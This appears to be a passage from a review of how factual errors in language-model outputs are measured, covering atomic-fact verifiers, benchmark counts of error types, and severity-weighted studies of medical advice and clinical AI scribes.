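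SAFE sends a Google query for each fact, as *SAGE* (2025) describes in a comparison of search-based evaluators. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and retrieves up to ten results. Its verifier reads only the title, link and short snippet of each result, and counts a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. Other claims are either contradicted or inconclusive, but VeriScore merges both into one "unsupported" category.

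Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims using the search results. The annotators found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The researchers then investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching again. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not decide the other 11.

Claims about connections are especially likely to end up undecided. For example, the verifier checked the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. It marked the claim unsupported because the search results did not mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. The researchers also found no evidence for or against the claim.

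If the splitter cuts a connection out of a claim, a false connection can pass. Keeping the connection doesn't guarantee a useful check either, because the claim gets longer and harder to verify, and a true connection may receive the same "unsupported" label as a false one. FActScore's claims about people averaged 7 words, while VeriScore's claims from answers to everyday "explain it simply" questions averaged 12.

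Small facts are not always easier to judge than whole sentences. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) gave six language models 1,000 pairs of short texts and asked whether the first text supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. They also had each model judge the atomic parts of the second text, then combined those verdicts by logical rules (for example, if one part is contradicted, so is the whole text). All six models were less accurate this way. GPT-4o was right on 88.5% of the pairs when it judged the whole text, but on only 81.9% when its verdicts on the parts were combined.

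### Averaging

The last step gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong dose. Equal weighting also rewards padding. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. It proposes counting only claims that are informative and not duplicates.

Some splitters produce padding even when nobody is trying to cheat. SAFE extracted separate claims from a passage about Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, including that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), human raters found that FActScore's splitter covered the text well but produced almost no unique claims. Its output included trivia such as "12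 Feb. 2025 is a date".

Missing facts don't affect the average. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE and VeriScore use F1@K, which combines precision with recall, but the recall part is based on the number of supported facts, without checking whether particular facts are included.

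### Scoring the Drug A answer

The Drug A answer can be split into eight facts. The strict verifier in the table accepts only facts that the source establishes, while the lenient one also accepts "prevented" based on the difference between 12% and 18%.

| Atomic fact | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Maker B ran the study | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The study followed 400 adults | Supported | Supported |
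| They were over 65 | Supported | Supported |
| The study lasted a year | Supported | Supported |
| 12% of users fell | Supported | Supported |
| 18% of non-users fell | Supported | Supported |
| The drug prevented falls | Unsupported | Supported |
| The drug is safe for all older adults | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| **Score** | **5/8 (62.5%)** | **6/8 (75%)** |

Atomic-fact scoring is a clear improvement on entity overlap, which gave the same answer a perfect score. The strict verifier flags the wrong relation, the overstated cause and the claim of safety. But "Maker B ran the study" lowers the score by the same amount as "The drug is safe for all older adults", even though the second error could put a patient in hospital.

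Neither verifier examines the word "therefore". The final claim fails only because the source contains nothing that would show the drug is safe. If the verifier could search the web and found a good trial showing that the drug was safe, the claim would pass and the strict score would rise to 6/8, even though the answer would still contain the invalid step.

The missing bleeding risk changes neither score, because no item on the list mentions it. Adding the warning would raise the strict score only from 5/8 to 6/9, or 67%, while adding eight trivial truths such as "Drug A is a drug" would raise it to 13/16, or 81%. Training a model to maximize this score would therefore reward trivia more than warnings.

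### How the size of a fact changes the score

The score also depends on how the splitter divides the answer. If it kept each sentence of the Drug A answer as a single claim, the same verifier would give a strict score of 0/3 instead of 5/8, because every sentence contains at least one error.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) ran several splitting methods on the same biographies and got different numbers of facts and different FActScores. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) reports that the averages in that comparison ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 facts per biography. A biography with four errors, each confined to one fact, would score about 80% with the coarsest method and 88% with the finest. Differences of this size could change the ranking of two models, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same splitter.

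Smaller facts make errors easier to pinpoint, because the verifier can reject one detail and accept the rest, but they preserve less of the context and the connections between details. Researchers have tried to balance precision against context.

### Molecular Facts: identifying the subject

Gunjal and Durrett studied facts that are too short to identify their subject. In their example, a model writes a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, and says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because a page about another Ann Jansson could support the claim. The rewritten fact should include "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

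They call such a statement a molecular fact and set two requirements. It must mean the same thing on its own as it did in the original text (decontextuality). Of the rewrites that do this, it should be the one that the most documents would support (minimality). Adding Jansson's date of birth would also identify her, but many accurate pages about her don't give it.

Their method prompts GPT-4 Turbo twice. The first prompt has the model identify the claim's subject and check whether it can recall several people or things with that name. If so, the model outputs a distinguishing feature, such as profession or location. The second prompt has the model add that feature to the claim, using the original answer as context.

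Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and, for supported claims, relied on the right person's page. They also inspected 25 claims by hand.

| Rewriting method | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average words per claim | Still ambiguous | Too much added |
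|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 | 28% | 56% |
| SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 | 76% | 0% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 | 24% | 24% |

Molecular facts were best at exposing unsupported claims and avoided most of the unnecessary detail that the simple prompt added. Even with this method, the verifier wrongly accepted 61% of the unsupported claims. The test was deliberately hard, because every claim had misleading evidence about a namesake, and the verifier was a small model.

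A second experiment measured the harm from adding too much to a claim. A rewriter might, for example, turn "The album was released in 2018" into a claim that also calls the album a compilation. If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the verifier rejects the whole claim, including the correct year. Gunjal and Durrett found that unnecessary additions caused this kind of error in 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple one. A biography contains dozens of facts, so even a low rate can lead the verifier to reject several that the evidence supports.

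Molecular facts make it clearer whom or what a claim is about, but they don't restore a "because" or "therefore" that the splitter removed.

### FactReasoner: weighing conflicting evidence

FActScore assumes that its source never contradicts itself, which is unrealistic for a web search. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. It represents each atomic fact and each retrieved passage as a true-or-false variable. A fact starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts with 0.99. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts each fact, and an inference algorithm combines the estimates.

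In the paper's example, one passage supports a fact with a strength of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a strength of 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the relative weights are:

fact true: 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08
fact false: (1 − 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.18

The probability that the fact is true is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31. Allowing for a 1% chance that each passage is wrong raises this to 0.32, so the system counts the fact as unsupported. If it then finds a third passage that contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59 and the fact becomes supported.

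Marinescu and colleagues tested three variants on the labelled biographies from FActScore, using Llama 3.1 70B. The simplest variant compares each fact only with the passages retrieved for it. Its F1, which combines precision and recall over the individual verdicts, was 0.71, slightly below FActScore's 0.73 and above VeriScore's 0.64. The second variant compares each fact with every passage retrieved for the whole answer, and had an F1 of 0.83. The third also compares the passages with one another, and had the same F1 as the second.

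On these biographies, the improvement came from sharing evidence between facts, and resolving conflicts between passages added nothing measurable. For instance, a passage retrieved to check someone's birthplace might also confirm their profession. Most relations between passages were agreement, so there was little to resolve. There might be more conflicts for the third variant to resolve in contested subjects such as medicine, which the test did not cover.

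Sharing evidence takes a lot of computation. A biography in the test had 31 facts on average, with up to three passages for each. If all 93 passages were different, the second variant would need 2,883 comparisons, whereas an ordinary verifier needs about 31 judgments. Comparing every pair of passages in both directions would add about 8,600 comparisons.

The graph links facts to passages and passages to each other, but it does not link facts to each other. A passage that reports bleeding can lower the probability that Drug A is safe, but the graph cannot record that the answer based its claim of safety on the figures on falls.

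### TriQua: keeping relations and qualifiers attached

TriQua, published in August 2026, changes the form of the facts themselves. It represents a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). For a more complex fact, it attaches qualifiers to the triple. The sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes:

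- base triple: (France, has population of, 64.5 million)
- qualifier: time, 2026
- qualifier: excludes, overseas departments

VeriScore would keep all this as one claim and reject it even if only the year were wrong. RefChecker, an earlier system that uses only triples, produces awkward facts such as ("France's population of 64.5 million", "recorded in", "2026").

The qualifiers cover several connections that other splitters tend to lose. They can specify when, where or under what condition something holds, its cause or reason, its place in a sequence and the source of the information. The instructions also require the model to keep hedges such as "may" and negations such as "not" inside the relation, so "may prevent falls" and "prevents falls" remain different claims. A qualifier can modify only the base triple, not another qualifier.

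The verifier reads a triple together with its qualifiers, so it judges each part in context. If the evidence does not support the fact, it marks every part that failed. The score then counts the parts separately:

TriQuaScore = supported triples and qualifiers ÷ all triples and qualifiers

The count leaves out duplicates. If the population sentence had the wrong year but was otherwise right, it would score 2/3.

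Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua with VeriScore and RefChecker on 157 biographies that people had already scored fact by fact. With Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua had the smallest error with all five models tested. When they scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points, which suggests that its advantage comes from giving partial credit. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the human scores, which also count small facts.

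The splitters differed more in what they preserved. A judge model checked whether the original text supported each extracted fact, and was instructed to reject any fact that had lost an "if", a "might" or a "most". On long answers about varied subjects, 98.5% of TriQua's facts passed, compared with 97.0% of VeriScore's and 92.9% of RefChecker's. Bare triples seem to be a poor format for conditional or abstract claims. VeriScore was better at producing facts that stand alone, with 98.0% doing so compared with 95.4% of TriQua's.

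These results don't show how many false connections TriQua catches, because biographies consist mostly of simple facts about people and the comparison doesn't separate errors by kind. In the Drug A answer, TriQua could attach the reason "it prevented falls" to the triple (Drug A, is safe for, all older adults), and a verifier could then reject the reason as well as the claim. TriQua could also extract the triple without a reason and lose "therefore" as before. Neither extraction would include the bleeding risk.

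Another test used 1,590 short claims supplied with evidence. Judging each claim whole worked better than all three systems that split claims into parts. With Qwen3.5-397B, it had an F1 of 86.2% to TriQua's 85.9%, but with the other four models it led TriQua by 1.9 to 4.1 points. One reason is that TriQua rejects a whole claim if it rejects any part of it.

The researchers examined 50 claims that the test's labels and the whole-claim verifier accepted but TriQua rejected. TriQua was too strict in 20 cases and split the claim badly in 4. In another 23, the claim itself was faulty, with an overstatement, a wrong scope, an unsupported detail or garbled wording. The test had counted those 23 rejections as mistakes.

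## How often each kind of error occurs

In FAVABench, a widely used count, wrong names, dates and numbers make up about half of all errors. That share depends heavily on which texts the annotators read and which labels they could choose from. Most detailed counts cover models that are now obsolete, and there appears to be no published count in which people sorted a current frontier model's errors by kind.

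### News summaries

Pagnoni and colleagues built their dataset, FRANK, from machine-generated summaries. Five systems wrote 1,250 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and four wrote 1,000 single-sentence summaries of articles from XSum. All the systems date from 2020 or earlier. Three crowd workers read each of the 4,942 sentences, decided whether it was factual and, if not, chose from seven kinds of error or "other".

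Agreement among the annotators was moderate. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, and 0.39 for the kind of error in sentences that all three annotators judged false.

Errors appeared in 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The most common errors in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were wrong entities and pronouns that referred to the wrong thing or to nothing. The most common in XSum were content that wasn't in the article and wrong entities. XSum had no discourse errors because its summaries are one sentence long, so they have no links between sentences to get wrong.

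As the systems improved, discourse errors made up a larger share of the errors that remained. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the two newest systems, BERTSum and BART, made errors in 23% and 27% of their summaries, compared with 74% for the weakest older system. The newer systems mainly reduced errors within a single statement, such as a wrong verb, name or place.

A type of error can make up a larger share of all errors without becoming more common. Suppose an old system makes 50 errors within statements and 10 between them, and a new one makes 15 within and 10 between. The share of errors between statements rises from 17% to 40%, although their number stays the same. FRANK's discourse group also includes faulty pronouns, so its growth can't be attributed to reversed events or false causal links alone.

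Pagnoni and colleagues then used the labels to test automatic metrics, including the two question-based ones, QAGS and FEQA. They controlled for the system and dataset behind each summary, because a metric can correlate with human judgments just by distinguishing weak systems from strong ones. With that control, QAGS had a correlation of only 0.13 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, far below the 0.55 its developers had found on a different sample. FEQA's correlation was about zero.

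To see which errors each metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlation. A drop means that the metric had been detecting that group, and a rise means that it had been scoring those errors wrongly. For both question-answering metrics, the correlation rose when discourse errors were left out. The researchers suggest that this is because the questions in the metrics' training data are mostly about entities. DAE, the metric that did best on discourse errors, checks the grammatical links between words against the source. The question-answering metrics were therefore weakest on discourse errors, which made up a larger share of the errors in better systems.

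### Answers to factual questions

For FAVABench, Mishra and colleagues gave 200 prompts to a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Twenty students checked the answers against web pages, with two students per answer. Between 60% and 70% of each model's answers contained at least one hallucination. The table shows each kind of error as a share of all errors.

| Kind of error | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
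|---|---|---|---|
| Entity: changing one entity corrects the sentence | 42.7% | 48.6% | 55.7% |
| Relation: a verb, preposition or adjective is wrong | 4.7% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Sentence: the evidence contradicts the whole statement | 18.9% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| Invented: the thing described does not exist | 14.2% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Subjective: an opinion that is not universally valid | 9.9% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
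| Unverifiable: no evidence either way | 9.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Relation errors look rare here partly because the paper defines them narrowly. Its example of a sentence error is "Messi was never captain for Argentina football team", which misstates how a real player and a real team are connected. Under a broader definition, this would be a relation error, as would an unknown part of the 16% to 20% in the sentence error row.

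Even the entity share is less certain than it looks in the table. The paper's appendix gives a different breakdown of the human-annotated data, with entity errors at 28.4%, relation errors at 2% and unverifiable statements at 40.3%. The two breakdowns must cover different errors or count them differently. The student annotators agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% of the time on its exact type.

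### Summaries of conversations

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) reports a kind of error that older systems hardly ever made. The study collected summaries of short everyday dialogues by GPT-4 (a version from June 2023) and Alpaca-13B, a small open model. Two linguists marked the passages that the dialogue did not support, and their markings overlapped by 67% on a measure that combines precision and recall. One author then sorted the errors by kind alone, so there is no agreement figure for that step.

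About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Across the two models, roughly 38% of errors were "circumstantial inferences", plausible conclusions that the dialogue doesn't directly support. For BART, the figure was 1%. In one dialogue, Peyton asks for a video game and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary gets both names right but describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, which is only a guess.

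Ferracane and colleagues think that such guesses can be reasonable in casual conversation, where speakers leave out what they both know. But inferring diabetes from talk about blood sugar would be more serious in a conversation between doctor and patient. An evaluator who accepted all these inferences would remove 38% of the errors and change every other category's share. For example, "logical errors" in the models' summaries would rise from 17% to 27% of the total. That category includes events in the wrong order, failures of common sense and statements that are wrong only because a detail is missing.

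Of the errors in which BART's summaries referred to the wrong person or thing, 95% were unclear or mistaken references, such as a pronoun pointing to the wrong speaker. For the newer models, 58% of such errors were misattributions, which credit information or a statement to the wrong source.

Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024), in *TOFUEVAL*, had separate labels for several of these less obvious errors. Five models, the strongest of them GPT-3.5-Turbo, summarized 100 transcripts of broadcast interviews and city council meetings, each time focusing on a given topic. Professional annotators checked 3,966 sentences. These are some of the errors they found:

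- **Reasoning:** A summary says three carmakers plan to cut 300,000 jobs in total, but the figures in the transcript add up to 100,000.
- **Modality:** A judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when the ruling only could allow it.
- **Meaning shift:** A trial is set to "begin", when it is set to resume.
- **Opinion as fact:** Airlines "have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one guest's opinion.

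The models made more errors, and less varied ones, on topics that the transcript barely touched. When the topic was central to the transcript, 17.5% of sentences about interviews and 14.4% of sentences about meetings contained an error, averaged over the five models. For topics the transcript barely touched, both figures rose to 27.8%. Much of the increase was information from outside the transcript, although GPT-3.5-Turbo added far less of it than the other models.

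GPT-4, used as a checker on the interview summaries, missed 69% of the faulty sentences about central topics and 34% of those about marginal ones. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues attribute the difference to outside information, which is more common in errors about marginal topics and relatively easy for detectors to find.

Annotators at first agreed modestly on whether a sentence was faulty, with a kappa of 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for meetings. The researchers then reviewed the flagged sentences and removed false alarms. The linguists who had designed the error categories reached a kappa of 0.78 on the kind of error, but only after four pilot rounds.

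### Newer models

Two counts published in 2026 cover newer models, neither of them at the frontier. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), the Arabic model Fanar-1-9B answered 4,000 questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Experts found errors in 44.7% of the answers and marked 2,419 faulty passages:

| Kind of error | Share of faulty passages |
|---|---|
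| Factual contradiction | 58.9% |
| Context inconsistency (unsupported claims, wrong sources) | 27.4% |
| Fabrication | 11.1% |
| Nonsensical or irrelevant answer | 1.5% |
| Logical inconsistency | 1.1% |

The largest category combines wrong names, dates and numbers with wrong causes, misdescribed events and confused concepts, so it is not a count of entity errors alone. The shares also vary widely by subject. Factual contradictions made up 92.6% of the errors in science, while context inconsistencies made up 60.9% of those in Islamic knowledge, where many questions call for an exact verse or source.

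The 1.1% rate for logical errors, about 27 passages, is weak evidence of how often models make them in long arguments. The answers left little room for reasoning, averaging 36 words when they contained errors and 27 when they didn't. Annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86 on the broad kinds of error and 0.80 on the finer ones. However, the second annotators were reviewing the experts' existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

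*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) covers 192 summaries of conversations between people and AI assistants. Llama 3.3 70B, released in December 2024, wrote the summaries. Two annotators checked each summary for each kind of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination appeared in 70.3% of the summaries. Most kinds of hallucination each appeared in 15% to 30% of them, including linking the wrong items together and reporting turns of the conversation in the wrong order. In 20.8%, the summary presented as fact something a speaker had said.

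The model skipped an entire turn of the conversation in 29.7% of the summaries. The omission rate rose to 73.4% when any missing detail counted, a standard that Ramnath and colleagues themselves call unrealistic for a summary.

The available figures for leading commercial systems cover only particular failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 3% and 13% of the web addresses these systems cited were fabricated. It also cites a separate test of whether the cited page supports the claim, in which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, so between 6% and 22% of citations failed. Checking that links work finds only invented pages, but the two tests suggest that real pages that don't support the claim are at least as common a problem, although the tests used different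 material.

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) finds substantial weaknesses in all six deep research agents it examines. It classifies hallucinations by the research stage where they arise, so its results can't be converted into shares of entity, relation or reasoning errors.

### Why no single share can be quoted

Even within the FAVABench figures, the share of errors that lie outside names and numbers varies widely with the definition used. The next table shows this share under four definitions.

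| Counted as non-entity errors | Out of | ChatGPT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation errors only | All errors | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Relation and sentence errors | Errors that the evidence contradicts | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| All except entity and invented | All errors | 43% | 34% | 35% |
| All except entity | All errors | 57% | 51% | 44% |

For ChatGPT, the figure ranges from 5% to 57% depending on the definition, even with the same annotator labels. The third row is closest to a definition that treats invented names as entity errors, but it also includes opinions, which some evaluators would leave out.

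All four rows leave out errors that the annotators were not looking for. Mishra and colleagues exclude mistakes in common-sense, numerical and logical reasoning, and their scheme has no label for omissions. If the students had also found 50 omissions for every 100 errors by ChatGPT, the 57% in the last row would have become 72%. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) merges nine annotated datasets and counts a summary as factually consistent if its only fault is an omission. It also drops discourse errors from its combined scheme, because they were uncommon and most of the datasets had no label for them.

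The prompts also affect how often each kind of error occurs. A quarter of the FAVABench prompts are templates that ask for listed details, such as "Explain A.C. Cesena, including information about ground, league." (Cesena is an Italian football club.) The answers are mostly names and figures, so most of their errors will be in names and figures. Answers about whether a drug is safe could contain more errors about causes and scope.

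Annotators can also label one false sentence in more than one way. Suppose University C ran the study of Drug A and Maker B paid for it. An annotator could correct "Maker B ran the study" by changing "Maker B" to "University C", which makes it an entity error under Mishra and colleagues' rule, or by changing "ran" to "funded", which would make it a relation error. In HalluTruthQA-4K, one answer credits Moses instead of Noah with building ships and cites the wrong verses. Replacing the name would correct the first mistake, yet the corpus gives this answer as an example of wrong source attribution, a form of context inconsistency. *HIVE* (2026), a hallucination detector, puts wrong entities, numbers and relations in a single class, which avoids the choice between them.

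Labelling choices especially affect the measured share of a rare kind of error. Of every 100 ChatGPT errors in FAVABench, about 43 are entity errors and 5 are relation errors. If annotators had labelled just 4 of those 43 as relation errors instead, the relation share would have almost doubled. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) extends the FAVABench categories to 30 languages. In the five languages with human labels, annotators agreed less on the kind of error than on whether there was one. The researchers published only overall hallucination rates because their detector was also too inaccurate at identifying the kind of error to estimate a rate for each.

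Two teams can get different results even from the same texts. Tang, Goyal and colleagues found that FRANK and another dataset, XSumFaith, contained many of the same summaries but had very different mixes of errors. For 98 summaries, the labels in the two datasets differed on whether there was any error. Part of the difference in the mix came from converting both sets of labels to a common scheme, but the teams had also defined the kinds of error differently.

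The errors annotators find depend partly on what they are told to look for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts reviewed answers to scholarly questions. Without guidance, only one to three mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one noticed a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. With a list of error types, five experts found invented citation details.

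Some schemes discount the words that carry a faulty connection. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of marked hallucinations, sorts the ones that detectors missed and includes a class for cases where the original label was doubtful. One example in that class is a marked passage that consists only of a discourse marker, a word that links statements. An annotator who flagged just "therefore" in the Drug A answer would have found a real error, but this analysis could treat the label as noise.

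Percentages from different studies may also have different denominators. HalluTruthQA-4K reports percentages of faulty passages, while DIAL-SUMMER reports percentages of summaries, which can add up to more than 100% because one summary can contain several kinds of error. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), where AI judges label the errors, the percentages are of all outputs, including those without errors. If 10% of all outputs reversed a relation and 20% contained any error, half of the faulty outputs would contain a reversed relation. Reading the 10% as a share of errors would therefore make reversed relations seem much less common than they are. Benchmarks with planted errors, such as *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), can't show how often each kind of error occurs naturally, because their designers decide how many of each kind to insert. None of these percentages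 reflects how much harm an error does.

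## Which kinds of error do harm

Most studies that grade errors by severity come from medicine, where doctors can judge what a mistake might do to a patient. In several of them, most of the serious errors are omissions, mainly because models make so many of them. But an individual hallucination is more likely to be serious than an individual omission.

### Medical advice

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested medical advice on 100 cases based on real consultations in which a doctor wrote to a specialist about a patient. Eight language models generated possible actions for each case, both good and bad, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms.

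An action rated 7 or higher belongs in the plan, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. Errors are mild for actions rated 3 or 7, moderate for those rated 2 or 8, and severe for those rated 1 or 9. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it that way.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, covered 31 models. Omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of severe ones. A 2026 revision focuses on 20 newer models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

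The benchmark also weights its scores by severity. Severe, moderate and mild errors have weights of 24, 8 and 1:

severity-weighted recall = weight of the needed actions recommended ÷ weight of all needed actions

Suppose a case calls for three actions, one at each level. A model that omits only the mild one has a recall of 32 ÷ 33, or 97%, while one that omits only the severe one has a recall of 9 ÷ 33, or 27%. Both would have a recall of 67% if the actions were weighted equally, as in an ordinary atomic-fact score.

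Harmful advice can pass a check of names even when the error is in what the response says rather than what it omits. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the paper's example of a weaker response, proposed giving the next dose slowly after preventive drugs. This recommendation is dangerous, even though every drug the response named is real.

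The omission figures describe only potential harm, since no patient received the advice. An omission here is an action that the model did not recommend, which is broader than a fact missing from a text. Even recommending actions at random gave an omission share of 63.9% in the first version, so part of the high share comes from how the cases are built. The automatic grader also often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question.

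However, the grader agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80 compared with 0.78). *IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, which measures clinical omissions, also found more harm from omission than from commission in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 had a mean omission harm of 1.13 and a mean commission harm of 0.09, and Claude Opus had 0.79 and 0.16. Claude Opus also did the grading, so comparisons between the models need some caution.

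### Clinical notes

AI scribes draft a note of a consultation for the doctor to sign. Because the conversation is a fixed source, an evaluator can count both what a note adds and what it leaves out.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each covering 25 mock consultations. Fifty doctors checked the resulting 450 notes. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

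| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors graded major | 84 | 286 |
| Share graded major | 44% | 16.7% |

A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely as an omission to be major, which is why Asgari and colleagues consider hallucinations more likely to cause harm. Yet omissions made up 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%, although the units differ because one missing fact can take up several sentences of conversation. The rate per error matters to a doctor who has found a mistake and wants to know how much to worry, but the number of major errors matters more when deciding what an evaluation should look for.

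The share of omissions graded major also depends on how many trivial omissions the annotators record. If they had ignored half of the 1,426 minor omissions, that share would have risen from 16.7% to 29%, but the number of major omissions would still be 286.

Changing the prompt could reverse the balance between hallucinations and omissions. With one prompt, 25 notes contained 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions. With another, which had GPT-4 fill in a structured form, they contained 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. When GPT-4 had to split the conversation into atomic facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, compared with an earlier prompt. GPT-4 is an old model and the team was testing its own product, so these numbers are better evidence of what can change the mix of errors than of how current scribes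 perform.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for commercial scribes. The researchers gave recordings of eight acted consultations to seven products between August 2024 and January 2025. Four doctors rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal), and the researchers averaged their ratings. The table shows the published percentages as counts per 1,000 errors, with an average of 4 or more treated as severe.

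| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 | Share severe | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 838 | 5.3% | 44 |
| Factual inaccuracy | 83 | 17.6% | 15 |
| Hallucination | 78 | 18.8% | 15 |

Omissions were less than a third as likely to be severe as hallucinations or factual inaccuracies, but still made up 60% of the severe errors. The omissions included missing details of medication, family history and smoking. The hallucinations included invented diagnoses and a non-smoker recorded as a pipe smoker. One factual inaccuracy named both parties correctly but reversed their roles, with the patient advised to contact a service that was going to contact them.

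Other audits of AI notes, which did not weight errors by severity, also found mostly omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. In two further audits, the share was 76.3% for five commercial platforms and 86.3% for notes by ChatGPT-4. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) found omissions in notes from all six scribes tested and no errors in names or numbers.

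The task can change this pattern. Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, tested a scribe that recorded medication histories from video. It made 10 omissions and 36 errors of commission, 27 of which were in patient details, drug names, or the strength and form of a drug. Checking names and numbers is valuable for a task like this, since a wrong strength could mean a wrong dose.

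### A census of three deployed scribes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited a more recent set of 565 notes, most of them written in August 2026. Three commercial scribes wrote the notes from the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, usually for one kind of failure at a time. It proposed 13,678 errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements.

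After this, 618 findings remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. Some findings describe the same error, and one estimate puts the number of distinct errors at about 265.

Omissions were 23.1% of the findings, far below the 54% to 86% in the earlier audits. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to their method. The two models upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, since a reviewer can look up an invented fact but has to judge whether a missing one mattered. If they had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, 10 were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor who reads only the relevant section could still miss it.

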